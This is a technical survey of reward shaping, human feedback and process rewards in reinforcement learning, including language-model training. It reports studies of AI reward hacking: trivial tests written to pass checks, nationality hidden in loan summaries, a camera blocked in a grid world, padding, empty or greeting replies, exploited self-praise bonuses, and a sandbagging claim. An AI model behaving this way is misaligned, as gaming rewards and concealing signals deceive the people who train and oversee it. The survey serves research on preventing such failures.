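In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats a person's ratings as long-run values. The agent trains a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict the person's rating of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It ignores future ratings, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the trainer considers an action's long-term effects before rating it.

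Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), gave a second reason: people praise much more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total. An agent that adds up such ratings can usually find some loop that earns net praise, and finishing the task would end the praise.

In the corridor, this is the same as the one-sided bonus. If the trainer gives 1 for each move towards G and ignores moves away from it, an agent at M earns more by moving back and forth than by finishing whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.62.

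Knox and Stone tested this with models that predicted the ratings of 19 people who had trained a car to rock its way up a hill. They trained new agents with each model as the reward function, using different discounts. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 agents ended up never reaching the top within the 400-step limit, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. At $\gamma = 1$ the agents drove well at first and then got worse, yet they collected more predicted praise than agents that considered only the immediate rating. The original trainers had rated agents that used a discount of zero and might have rated others differently. A second experiment, in which people trained agents that already used the discount under test, also favoured heavy discounting.

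A discount of zero also has a drawback, because the agent can then learn from the rating model how to act but not what the task is meant to achieve. If something blocks the usual route, an agent given the goal can search for another, while a TAMER agent has only ratings of the old route.

Knox and Stone (2010) describe human feedback as "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task reward as poor in information but flawless. TAMER agents learned faster at first, but many agents trained on the task reward later overtook them. To get both benefits, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of adding a finished rating model, $\hat H$, to an agent that learns from the task reward. Some changed the reward, either by adding $\hat H$ with a shrinking weight or by using its highest value in each state as a potential. Others used $\hat H$ for the starting Q-values or as an extra input. Two influenced only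 the choice of action and did not change the updates, much as explicit shaping later did.

They required the human influence to fade so that the best policies would stay the same. In three of the eight methods, it shrank by 2% after each episode, leaving about 13% after 100 episodes. Several methods beat both TAMER and learning from the task reward alone, though the tests covered one task and used rating models from two trainers. In Knox and Stone's follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, the agent learned from both signals at the same time.

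### COACH and feedback that follows the agent

TAMER assumes that a person would give the same action the same rating throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. In two practice episodes, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the same tolerable but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating of its first step was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after tolerable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, so how people rated the same step depended on what the dog had done before.

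An advantage changes in the same way. Suppose three actions return 0, 0.5 and 1. While the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +0.5. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.5, and the best one has an advantage close to zero. A trainer who rates by advantage therefore praises an action when it is an improvement, criticises the same action later, and stops praising good behaviour once it is routine.

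MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla\log\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $f$ is the person's rating and $\alpha$ the learning rate. It follows the true policy gradient on average if the average rating is $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $Q^\pi$ is the expected return under the current policy and $v$ may be any function of the state. The advantage is one such rating. The person takes over the job of the critic, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes it.

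A trainer who adds the same amount to the rating of every action in a state therefore causes no bias, but one who overrates a particular action does.

The dog experiment supports only part of this argument. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in *Minecraft*, assumes that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. But a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, and people rated it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with what they wanted from it.

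MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget. In one demonstration, many quick rewards taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball. A single further reward for staying made it drive off, because the smaller reward lowered the model's estimate of what staying was worth. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the action more likely.

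*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when trainers' ratings don't mean what COACH assumes. COACH leaves out the discount, which causes errors if the ratings are step rewards. Suppose one route gives 4 now and 10 on the next step, and another gives 10 now. The first is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH steers the agent toward it whatever $\gamma$ is. The paper proposes E-COACH, which restores the factor $\gamma^t$ and applies each rating to all earlier actions in the episode. With step rewards, E-COACH has the same average update as REINFORCE.

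Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH also converges when the ratings are advantages or votes. For votes, they argue that always agreeing with the trainer earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, the highest possible total. This assumes that the votes never stop, but in the corridor they stop at G, so shuttling earns more than always agreeing. E-COACH also loses COACH's protection against generous trainers, because a constant added to every rating rewards long episodes. In a 10×10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of rating, while TAMER did badly with step rewards. They cite behavioural evidence suggesting that people seldom give step rewards anyway.

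### Counting votes

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about the best action. Suppose there are two actions, equally likely to be right at first, and each label is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others. If an action has $n$ more positive than negative labels, Bayes' rule makes the probability that it is right

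$$\frac{C^n}{C^n + (1-C)^n}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, one positive label gives a probability of 80% and three give 98.5%. The agent can then multiply this by the probability from its own policy and rescale. If its own experience gives the action a probability of 10%, three positive labels raise that to about 88%. If experience later lowers the 10% to 0.1%, the same three labels raise it only to about 6%. Strong experience therefore outweighs a fixed number of labels without a schedule for fading them out.

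The method's weak point is its assumption that a trainer's errors are independent. A trainer with a mistaken belief repeats the error, and ten wrong labels multiply the odds of the wrong conclusion by about a million. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the method ignores the agent's current policy. When a trainer praises a mediocre action because it is an improvement, the agent counts the praise as evidence for the wrong action. A related method, SABL, also estimates how often a trainer gives explicit feedback, so that it can treat silence as evidence.

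### Written feedback

A trainer can give reasons in a written comment but not in a rating. In May 2026, Ye and Benton, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether comments from a scarce expert can keep a cheaper judge accurate. They trained one language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in AI alignment. A copy of each model served as the judge that supplied the reward. The expert periodically wrote evaluations of new work, which Ye and Benton used to revise the judge. They used a stronger language model as the expert so that they could afford to compare this method with using the expert's own scores throughout, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations.

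The table shows how much of the gain from direct expert scoring each method achieved, and how many times fewer expert evaluations it needed.

| Judge | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never revised | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on expert comments | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert comments, less data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
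| Fine-tuned on expert comments, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Ye and Benton needed some expert evaluations even with the unrevised judge, to decide when to stop training. If training continued, the model soon learned to score well with the judge while the expert's scores fell. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of every revision, although it had as much data as the best story judge. A judge trained only on the expert's comments did about as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both comments and scores. This suggests that the comments mattered most, but the numerical judge also differed by predicting scores directly, without first reasoning in words.

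Ye and Benton give a simple condition for when an imperfect judge helps. For a small update, the change in the expert's average score is approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{expert}}$ the expert's score and $A_{\text{judge}}$ the advantage according to the judge. A biased judge can therefore still improve the model, provided that it tends to prefer the same answers as the expert. In practice this agreement weakened as training went on, and the expert's score sometimes fell even while the two still agreed on average. They ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may be less consistent than the model that stood in for them.

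### When the task reward is itself a judgement

Knox and Stone could call the task reward flawless because it defined success. If that is right, an adviser's influence should always fade. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes this view when rewards are sparse. Almost every string of characters is useless as an email, so an agent that starts by writing random strings needs partial credit to make progress. Christiano would treat partial credit as a hint about a fixed problem, rely on it early in training and gradually switch to the actual reward.

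But many tasks have no reliable reward to move to. Christiano points out that people cannot score outcomes consistently, so small differences are lost in the noise. To judge whether a cup of coffee is good for somebody, one could estimate their happiness in a year with and without it and subtract, but the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. If each score has a standard deviation of 10 points and the true difference is 1 point, it takes about 200 pairs of scores to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 point. Christiano therefore suggests asking people directly which of two actions is better.

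An agent also cannot wait 40 years to learn whether a decision was good, so someone has to predict the consequences and include that prediction in the reward. The adviser's judgement is then part of the objective, and if its influence faded, nothing would replace it.

### Training on approval alone

Ratings may deserve a permanent role for another reason, which is that an agent can learn to corrupt the measurement of outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, consider strategies in which an early step makes a later evaluation unreliable. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

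$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. Later rewards do not count towards earlier actions. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer beforehand.

This is nearly the same as Cheng and colleagues' shortened horizon at $\lambda = 0$, with approval in place of the heuristic. The difference is that Farquhar and colleagues keep the horizon short on purpose.

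Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code across ten runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this subtly affected its learning.

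In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions. The penalty for mentioning nationality probably did not cause the model to hide it, since the result was much the same when the penalty's sign was accidentally reversed.

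The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA, the agent pushed in only one. Even when the approval was noisy, there was still some horizon at which the agent behaved well without blocking the camera.

The protection depends on how the overseer forms the approval. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and used the accuracy of the copy's decision as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because summaries that revealed nationality led to better decisions. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the signal and bet on it. Approval is safest when it depends on whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this also restricts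 the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer to let the overseer predict how useful the action will be, since people can judge many plans they could not have devised.

### The case against

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, partly out of concern that an agent may learn to pursue long-term goals even if training never rewards it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not rule out such behaviour, though it removes one incentive for it. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers.

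Ngo also doubted that approval differs much from reward, because people mostly judge an action by the outcome they expect. An agent that maximises approval would then seek much the same outcomes as one that maximises reward. One reply is that people also judge by rules and habits. Most would reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, for example, without first working out the consequences. Even where approval estimates an outcome, the overseer makes the estimate beforehand, so a trick the overseer does not foresee gains no approval.

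The same feature makes approval harder to give. Suppose an agent sends an email and the overseer cannot tell whether it was a good idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait and reward the agent later if a useful reply arrives. With approval alone, the overseer has to guess now. The overseer could wait for the reply before rating the email, but the loan experiment shows the danger of basing approval on results. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to stop models from flattering users. Their proposal addresses a fault within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues would rather use other methods for such faults than let outcomes influence approval again.

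The cost could be largest where the agent might surpass its overseers. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably not have found it. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on a closely related proposal, accepts that approval before action stops training from gradually reinforcing bids for power that nobody notices. But it warns that the cost in capability might be "potentially infinite", meaning that the resulting AI could do nothing significant. The essay assumes AI that learns by planning with a model of the world and a critic, and allows that language models may be different.

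For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA. They see a role for MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, because training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it. A developer who sees no long-term cheating has little reason to prevent it. But the cheating may be mistaken for ordinary error, as when a coding agent causes bugs by leaving out safety checks to make its programs faster. Nobody has yet measured how much approval-based training reduces performance on realistic tasks, and much of the reduction will depend on how well overseers can judge a step in advance.

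### Unbiased for which objective

Whether MONA's gradient is biased depends on the objective. Suppose an agent writes either thorough or trivial tests, with equal probability, and the overseer approves of both equally. The agent then writes code that passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. On the trainer's hidden tests, the code scores 0.6 if the agent wrote thorough tests and 0.3 if it wrote trivial ones. The table shows the average update to the logit for writing trivial tests, and its bias relative to two objectives.

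| Training | Average update | Bias for the measured reward | Bias for the hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | +0.1 | 0 | +0.175 |
| MONA | 0 | −0.1 | +0.075 |

Ordinary training gives an unbiased gradient of the measured reward, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. Correcting MONA's bias relative to that reward would restore the incentive to write them. If the overseer foresaw the problem and rated thorough tests 0.3 higher, MONA's average update would be −0.075, which equals the gradient of the hidden score.

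## Step-by-step rewards in training language models

A language model may write thousands of tokens before anyone can check its answer, so it has a severe sparse-reward problem. As before, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the reward is usually zero until the model finishes, and that the discount is usually 1 because every answer has a finite length. Some trainers treat a whole line of reasoning as one action, which shortens the episode.

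An outcome reward scores only the final result, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution. A process reward scores one step of the work and usually comes from a process reward model, a second network trained to judge steps.

### How padding beats a correct answer

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.8 to any step that looks plausible, a correct final answer earns 1, and the return is the usual sum of these rewards. Ten plausible steps that end in a wrong answer then score 8, while three that end in the right answer score $2.4 + 1 = 3.4$. The language model can produce the ten steps without writing anything false until the end, for example by restating the question, defining notation and announcing a plan. Two such steps add 1.6 to the return, more than the 1 added by a correct answer.

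Raising the outcome reward only moves the threshold, as lowering the bonus did in the corridor. A correct answer would have to earn more than 5.6 for the short solution to outscore the longer one here, and more than 13.6 for it to outscore one with 20 plausible steps. Subtracting 1 from every process reward would reverse the incentive, because each step would then earn −0.2 and the model would gain by stopping early.

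Estimates of the chance of success cause the same problem when a trainer uses them as step rewards. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step using an estimate of how often a strong language model would answer the question correctly from that point. The model being trained learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. The strong model could still answer it after each rephrasing, so each one scored well.

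Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that summing process rewards can make training collapse within a few dozen updates. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public collection of reasoning steps that people had labelled for correctness, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The collapse came at training step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent it. In one example from training, the opening steps, which only planned the work, scored higher than the steps that attempted the solution, so the model could raise its return by planning without solving the problem.

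### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

An answer with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 is now worth 0.1, however many plausible steps the model adds. The low score counts against every step up to the worst one, and later steps get no credit. In practice, the program multiplies each score $r$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r/T}$ and then adds up the results as usual. With the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the worst step here gets 99.8% of the weight.

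The table shows average scores on the five benchmarks, in percent, with minimum-form credit for the process rewards.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Process, plus outcome on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Models trained with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The combination scored best for all three models, but its 5-point lead over outcome rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because nine tenths of it comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, and each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run.

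Scoring a solution by its lowest step reward does not preserve the final-answer objective. A wrong answer whose steps all look good scores higher than a right answer with one awkward step. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the model has an incentive to write less instead of an incentive to pad. When trained with process rewards alone, the model began reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, at training step 270. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The process reward model scored each step from the text up to that point, so a harmless greeting got a high score even though no solution followed it.

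The choice of baseline also mattered. When the researchers subtracted the group's average reward per step from each step's reward, answers with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to write one enormous step. Training with outcome rewards also failed in another run, collapsing within five updates after the answer checker accepted a few long, repetitive answers as correct.

### Errors in the scorer

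Process reward models accept incorrect steps far more often than they reject correct ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a solution can contain many correct steps before the one that spoils it. A network trained on such data learns that most steps are correct. The table shows how often several scorers accept correct and incorrect steps on the PRMBench benchmark.

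| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

Wrongly accepting a bad step does more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one, Agrawal and colleagues argue. They prove this for a simpler use of scorers, in which a program samples many solutions and picks one that the scorer accepts. If a fraction $p$ of the solutions is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct solution and a fraction $\alpha$ of the incorrect ones, the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

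$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.69$, it never exceeds 27%. Cutting $\alpha$ to 0.47 raises the limit to 35%. If the scorer makes only the opposite mistake, more samples eventually make up for it. But real scorers make both mistakes, and rejecting good solutions then lowers the limit too. If the improved scorer also rejected 30% of the correct solutions, the limit would fall back to 27%.

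PRISM trains the scorer on pairs of possible next steps after the same text, one right and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the right one higher. To get difficult examples without more labelling, it takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as wrong because it comes too soon. This raised the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000. The share of incorrect steps that the scorer accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

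Adding up the scores can still reward padding when the scorer is trained on pairs. Adding the same number to both scores in a pair leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine how high the scores are overall. A PRISM scorer could rank the steps perfectly at every point and still give all of them about 0.8, so extra steps would again raise the total.

Similar errors arise when a language model grades open-ended work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the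 answer itself or a particular layout.

In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps, and generally sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers early in training. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On an instruction-following benchmark, training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score from 31.7 to 23.7.

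### Rewarding progress

A different repair is to reward the change in the chance of success instead of its level. Setlur and colleagues estimate this chance with a second model, the prover, which tries to complete the solution from each point. Let $P(s)$ be the prover's success rate from state $s$. The reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(s') - P(s).$$

A step that only rephrases the question gets no reward because it leaves the prover's success rate unchanged. This looks like potential-based shaping with the success rate as the potential and a discount of 1, except that the final potential is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the success rate goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.4 and the answer turns out wrong. The steps get rewards of $+0.3$, $-0.1$ and $-0.4$, which add up to $-0.2$.

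If the model received the full sum of these rewards from each step onwards, it would get $R - P(s)$, where $R$ is the outcome reward. That is the outcome reward again, minus a baseline. Training would keep the final-answer objective but gain no new direction from the prover. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress. They multiply the score $\nabla\log\pi$ of each step by

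$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[P(s') - P(s)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the model's own expected success after the step and $\alpha$ is a weight. In the example, the first step earns a bonus of $0.3\,\alpha$ although the solution failed. The model can therefore learn a useful opening before it has ever finished a solution.

The progress reward helps by biasing the update. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 40% after step B, but the prover succeeds 30% of the time after A and 70% after B. The outcome reward favours A by 0.2 and the progress reward favours B by 0.4, so the update favours B whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one update, but do not claim policy invariance. The bound rises when the prover's success rate varies more between steps, and falls when the steps that are good for the prover differ from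 those that are good for the model.

The prover must therefore differ from the model, but not too much. If the prover is the model itself, the bonus equals the model's own advantage, and the average update is just the ordinary one multiplied by $1+\alpha$. A prover that is too strong succeeds from any point in a solution, so it gives no signal. One way to build a prover is to give the model $K$ tries and count a success if any of them succeeds, which turns a success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^K$. A step that raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 then raises the prover's rate by 0.25 if $K = 4$, but by only 0.03 if $K = 32$. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search for solutions, $K = 4$ worked best.

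The training experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. Adding progress rewards to outcome rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% and reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, even though the models in training soon surpassed it. This fits the idea that a useful prover has to distinguish good steps from bad ones but need not be better at solving the problem. After training with progress rewards, the models also solved more problems when allowed many attempts, which suggests that they kept a wider range of approaches.

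### SHAPE and its length-dependent discount

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, use progress to make reasoning shorter as well as more accurate. They split each answer into segments and estimate the potential $\Phi$ at each boundary by forcing the model to finish quickly several times and counting the correct answers. The advantage of segment $k$ is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,\big[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big],$$

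where $\alpha = 0.3$ and the discount $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer.

This breaks policy invariance. The training itself does not discount, so the shaping rewards over an answer of $K$ segments add up to

$$\Phi(s_{K+1}) - \Phi(s_1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_{k+1}).$$

The last term penalizes length, and the penalty is larger where success already looks likely, so the model has more freedom to explore when success looks unlikely. SHAPE also credits each segment with only its own shaping reward, so the intermediate potentials would not cancel even with $\gamma_k = 1$.

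Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a variable discount changes the original objective, but prove a weaker property they call task consistency. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, every correct answer has a higher total reward than every incorrect one. But this property ranks individual answers, while training compares policies, which produce a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. At their settings, the tax can reach 0.03 per segment. A policy that is right 90% of the time with long segments can therefore earn less per segment than one that is right 88% of the time with short segments. The trainer may welcome that trade, but the final-answer objective would favor the more accurate policy.

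In tests on five mathematics benchmarks with three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, SHAPE raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points and shortened answers by 23% to 32%. Lowering the minimum discount to 0.7 hurt performance badly. At 0.7, a long segment that raises the success rate from 5/8 to 7/8 receives a slightly negative shaping reward.

The SHAPE paper also compares its method with MRT, a 2025 method whose advantage is $R + \alpha\,[R - \Phi(s_k)]$. It argues that MRT encourages "sandbagging", in which the model gets into difficulty on purpose to collect a larger bonus for recovering, and it reports more drops in potential late in MRT training. The formula alone does not explain these drops. $\Phi(s_k)$ depends only on the text before the segment, so it is a baseline, and the segment that caused the difficulty gets no credit for the later recovery. MRT in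 this form therefore keeps the final-answer objective, and the drops may have another cause.

### Spreading the final score over the tokens

A trainer can also divide an existing final score among the tokens of an answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reward model that gives a finished answer one score, $R$. The model's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to its internal summary of the text. The method gives token $t$ a reward of $w_t R$, where $w_t$ is the token's attention weight and the weights add up to 1. This needs almost no extra computation, and it made training faster and more stable in three settings, including dialogue.

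Chan and colleagues argue that the method is potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the share paid so far:

$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{i \le t} w_i.$$

But a potential must depend only on the current state, and both $R$ and the weights depend on the finished answer. The final potential is also $R$, when it should be zero. The total reward is still a multiple of $R$, so an algorithm that credits every token with the whole total keeps the final-answer objective.

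Most algorithms, including PPO, credit a token only with the rewards from that point on. This is normally harmless because an action cannot affect earlier rewards, but here the last token changes the score that the program divides among all the earlier ones. Suppose the last token can be X, which gives the answer a score of 1, or Y, which gives it 0.5. If the last token gets 10% of the attention after X and 50% after Y, its own share is 0.1 for X and 0.25 for Y. The model therefore learns to choose Y, which gives the worse answer. Chan and colleagues usually mix the shares with the original reward at the end, and in this example X earns more than Y as long as the shares make up less than 77% of the mixture.

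*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) contains a simpler version of the same mistake. Its method scores the quality of the reasoning so far and rewards each change in this score, which the paper claims preserves policy invariance. The changes add up to the score of the complete answer, so the model keeps a bonus for good-looking reasoning whether or not the answer is right. As Grześ's rule for final states implies, subtracting the final score at the end would restore invariance but also cancel the bonus.

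### What group normalisation does to small rewards

Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero adds the same total to every attempt at a question. GRPO cancels this total when it subtracts the group's mean reward, so the shaping still leaves the objective unchanged but has no effect on training.

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO can turn small differences in shaping reward into large advantages. Suppose four failed attempts have shaping totals of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are about $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$. One success among three failures, with no shaping, gets an advantage of 1.73, so the highest-scoring failure counts about three-quarters as much as a real success. Lowering the weight of the shaping reward does not fix this, because making the shaping a hundred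 times smaller gives the same advantages.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step, the agent, Qwen3-4B, predicted its next observation and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These rewards telescope, so they can change an episode's return by at most 0.1. But the program normalised each step's reward separately, before the rewards could cancel. The table shows average success late in training.

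| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, usual normalisation | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual normalisation | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups without a success left out | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, mean subtracted but no division | 52.6% |

With the usual normalisation, the agent sought out situations it could predict perfectly and stopped solving tasks. This happened at weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, as the arithmetic implies. Random rewards of the same size lowered success to 23.4%, but did not cause a complete collapse because the agent could not learn to control them. Most of these results come from single runs. The potential depended on the agent's own predictions, so the classical theorem would not have applied even without normalisation.

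Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. Wang then added supervised training on the same predictions alongside the reinforcement learning. Success rose to 69.3% in the first run, but to 76.0% with the correct predictions shuffled and 73.4% with random strings in their place. The extra training seems to have helped for reasons unrelated to the content of the predictions.

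*TACO* (2026), which rewards a model for the change in correctness that comes from using a tool, describes the limits of the guarantee more carefully. It presents its link to potential-based shaping as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", partly because GRPO normalises the rewards. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, reports that the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to using a critic for long tasks, replacing group comparisons with PPO and token-level advantages.

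### A teacher's probabilities as advice

A stronger language model can advise on every token without a separate scorer. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. If $\pi$ is the student and $q$ the teacher, the reward for token $y_t$ after text $s_t$ is

$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

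The reward for a token is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Zhang lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose developers report using such methods.

The expected sum of these rewards is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution over whole answers is from the teacher's. *PowerOPD* (2026) notes that, unlike an ordinary reward, this reward depends on the student's probabilities. This dependence adds a term to the gradient, but the term averages to zero for the same reason a baseline's does. A policy gradient that credits each token with all later rewards therefore points, on average, in the direction that reduces the divergence over whole answers.

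In practice, most programs credit a token with only its own $r_t$. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes this to high variance and length-related bias when the rewards accumulate. Zhang shows that the shortcut gives an unbiased gradient estimate for a different objective, the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities with the text so far held fixed. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) obtains the same local gradient by directly minimising a loss based on the squared log-ratio.

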